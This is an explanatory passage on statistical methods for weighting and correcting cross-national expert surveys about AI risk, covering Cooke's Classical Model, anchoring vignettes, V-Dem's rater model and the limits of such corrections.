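Performance weighting gives more weight to experts who did better on test questions with known answers, regardless of their nationality. The best-known version is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke published in 1991. Analysts have used it for volcanic hazards, food-borne disease and the melting of ice sheets.

Each expert answers a set of test questions to which the analyst knows the answers and the expert doesn't. For each quantity, the expert states a value it has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value it has a 95% chance of falling below. These three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. The *calibration score* measures how well they do. If a share sₖ of the N true values falls in bin *k*, where the expert's own statements imply pₖ, the analyst calculates

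T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)].

The score is the probability that an expert whose stated chances were right would get a T at least this large by bad luck. It comes from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A perfect match gives T = 0 and a score of 1.

The *information score* rewards narrow ranges. On each question, let rₖ be the fraction of the whole plausible range that bin *k* covers. The score is the average over all questions of

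p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄).

For a quantity between 0 and 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15 for information, and one who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

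Calibration usually affects an expert's weight far more than information does. The next table compares four experts who have equal information scores and each answered 20 test questions. Their errors are split evenly above and below their ranges, and they differ only in how often the true answer falls outside the range they called 90% certain.

| True values outside the 90% range | Calibration score | Share of the total weight |
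| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 20 | 1.00 | 58% |
| 4 of 20 | 0.62 | 36% |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 | 6% |
| 8 of 20 | 0.006 | less than 1% |

Two experts hold 94% of the weight. If both were American, the result would be almost entirely American, even with an international panel. Someone who only wants accuracy could accept this, provided the test questions didn't favour people who know the United States. Critics of the method have long objected that the weights depend on the choice of questions. They also object that the calibration score isn't a *proper* scoring rule, which means experts can sometimes expect to gain by misstating their beliefs.

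The calculation also assumes that the test questions are independent. Questions about Chinese chip output in five successive years are not, because one unexpected surge would make an expert wrong on all five. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated experts whose stated probabilities were exactly right. Only 5% of them should score below 0.05, but 68% did when given 100 strongly related questions. In three real studies (on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil and growth), he estimates that the 18 to 21 test questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

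Calleo proposes a corrected score that counts related questions as fewer than they are, but this correction can't fully solve a problem that matters for national comparisons. Suppose most American experts underestimate Chinese chip output on every question. They may be biased against China, or everyone may have had good reason to expect less and one surprise affected all the outcomes. Calleo points out that a single set of outcomes can't fully separate these explanations. The uncorrected method would take away nearly all the Americans' weight in either case.

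Good test questions for AI risk are hard to find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that recent benchmarks for comparing human and AI forecasters don't yet cover the technical questions most relevant to AI risk. An expert who predicts next year's chip sales well may have no special insight into human extinction. Experts also can't be scored on whether an army should own autonomous weapons, because that question has no correct answer.

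### Correcting for how people use a scale

Weights change how much an answer counts but not the answer itself, so if a "4" means something different in Beijing and Boston, the analyst has to correct the answers. Gary King and colleagues proposed *anchoring vignettes* for this in 2004. Respondents rate a few short invented cases on the same scale as the real one, and the analyst uses these cases as fixed points for the correction.

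Say two experts rate the danger of the AI race from 1 (slight) to 5 (extreme). They also rate two invented races. In the mild one, companies in two countries compete to sell chatbots while their governments meet every month. In the severe one, both armies train AI systems in secret and have stopped talking to each other.

| | Expert in Shanghai | Expert in Seattle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild invented race | 1 | 3 |
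| Severe invented race | 3 | 5 |
| Actual race | 4 | 4 |
| Position of the actual race | Worse than the severe case | Between the two cases |

The expert in Shanghai thinks the actual race is worse than the severe case, and the expert in Seattle thinks it is milder, but an ordinary survey would count them as agreeing because both answered 4. Correcting with vignettes can even reverse a national comparison. In King and colleagues' best-known example, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico rated theirs, but the order reversed after the correction.

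The method assumes that everyone understands the invented cases in the same way. That assumption would fail if Chinese readers took the secretive army to be American and American readers took it to be Chinese. The method also assumes that people apply the same standard to the invented and the real case. A cautious respondent may describe an imaginary government frankly and their own politely, and the corrected results would then show politeness as a real difference.

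The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg faces a similar problem, because it asks experts around the world to rate political institutions, usually in countries they know well. An expert used to harsh repression might call a country's press "mostly free" when a Norwegian would not. V-Dem's statistical model treats each rating as the result of three things: the true level in the country, the expert's error, and the personal cut-offs at which the expert moves from one answer to the next. If country *c* has the true level z, expert *j* chooses category *k* with the probability

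Φ(τⱼ,ₖ − βⱼz) − Φ(τⱼ,ₖ₋₁ − βⱼz),

where the τs are the expert's cut-offs, βⱼ measures how reliably the expert's ratings follow the true level, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model expects experts from the same country to have similar cut-offs. It learns how strict each group is from experts who rate several countries and from anchoring vignettes, much as studies of skating judges learn who is generous from the scores they give to foreigners.

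V-Dem's model could be adapted if experts from many countries rated the same objects, such as the safety practices of ten AI companies. It can't correct the 2019 ratings of US–China competition, because each person rated that problem only once and the rating was an opinion. The model assumes that press freedom has one true level, which experts perceive imperfectly. A question about priorities may have no true answer, and a model that treated disagreement as error would remove the differences of opinion that the survey was designed to measure.

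### What the corrections can't do

All these methods work with the answers people gave. If nobody in Russia replies, there are no Russian answers to weight. An MRP model would still produce an estimate for Russia, based on what researchers in other countries said.

Weighting can also increase the error that self-censorship causes. Suppose 28% of a country's researchers would refuse to work on weapons, but only 15% dare to say so. If the country makes up 10% of the sample, the missing 13 points lower the overall result by 1.3 points. If weighting raises the country's share to 50%, the error grows to 6.5 points.

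A correction that removes national differences may also remove knowledge. Suppose Chinese experts put the American lead in AI at four months and American experts put it at eight. An analyst who regards the gap as bias could shift both groups to six. If the Chinese experts know more about unreleased Chinese models and the true lead is four months, this would make the better forecasts worse. Similarly, raising the low rating that China-educated researchers gave to preventing mass surveillance would probably hide a real difference of opinion, because their ratings of the 13 problems as a whole were not low. An analyst needs separate evidence of bias, such as forecasts checked against outcomes, before removing a gap.

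### Results by country, with reasons

Researchers could instead publish each country's results separately, with the number of respondents, the spread of their answers and the reasons they gave. Readers could then apply whichever weights suit their purpose. Zhang and colleagues made the calculations above possible by publishing the mean, standard error and number of answers for each group. But they didn't ask respondents to explain these ratings. One open question would have helped show whether the 17 China-educated researchers feared war or the loss of their visas.

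Some methods for estimating AI risk already collect experts' reasons. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts follow a four-step procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), and skilled forecasters question their reasoning during the discussion. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) asks assessors to state their starting assumptions so that others can see where they disagree. It also uses a structured discussion to reduce extreme differences between assessors. On a panel of two Chinese and ten American experts, the Chinese experts might change their estimates because they had learned something or because they were outnumbered. Publishing the estimates from before and after discussion would at least show how far each group moved.

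Reporting results separately by country also has drawbacks. If a country has only three respondents, colleagues could guess who said what, and newspapers might report the average of those three as the country's view. A minimum group size of perhaps 20 would reduce both problems, but it would have excluded the China-educated group from the 2019 results on US–China competition.

Surveys of AI researchers have rarely used these corrections. Zhang and colleagues weighted their comparison sample of the American public to match US adults, but they describe no weighting of researchers by country. Grace and colleagues gave equal weight to the two forms of their timing questions, but they describe no weighting by region. Both teams, as well as Michael and colleagues, checked how their respondents differed from a wider group but did not adjust the answers.

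Weighting is more common in surveys of other groups. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled the public in seven countries, weighted each national sample by age, gender and education. *Everything You Need to Know About CS Education* (2025), a survey of more than 18,000 people, gave extra weight to countries with too few respondents. The calibration exercises in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* prepare experts to think in probabilities rather than weight them by their scores. No published survey seems to have used MRP, Cooke's weights or anchoring vignettes to compare AI experts from different countries.
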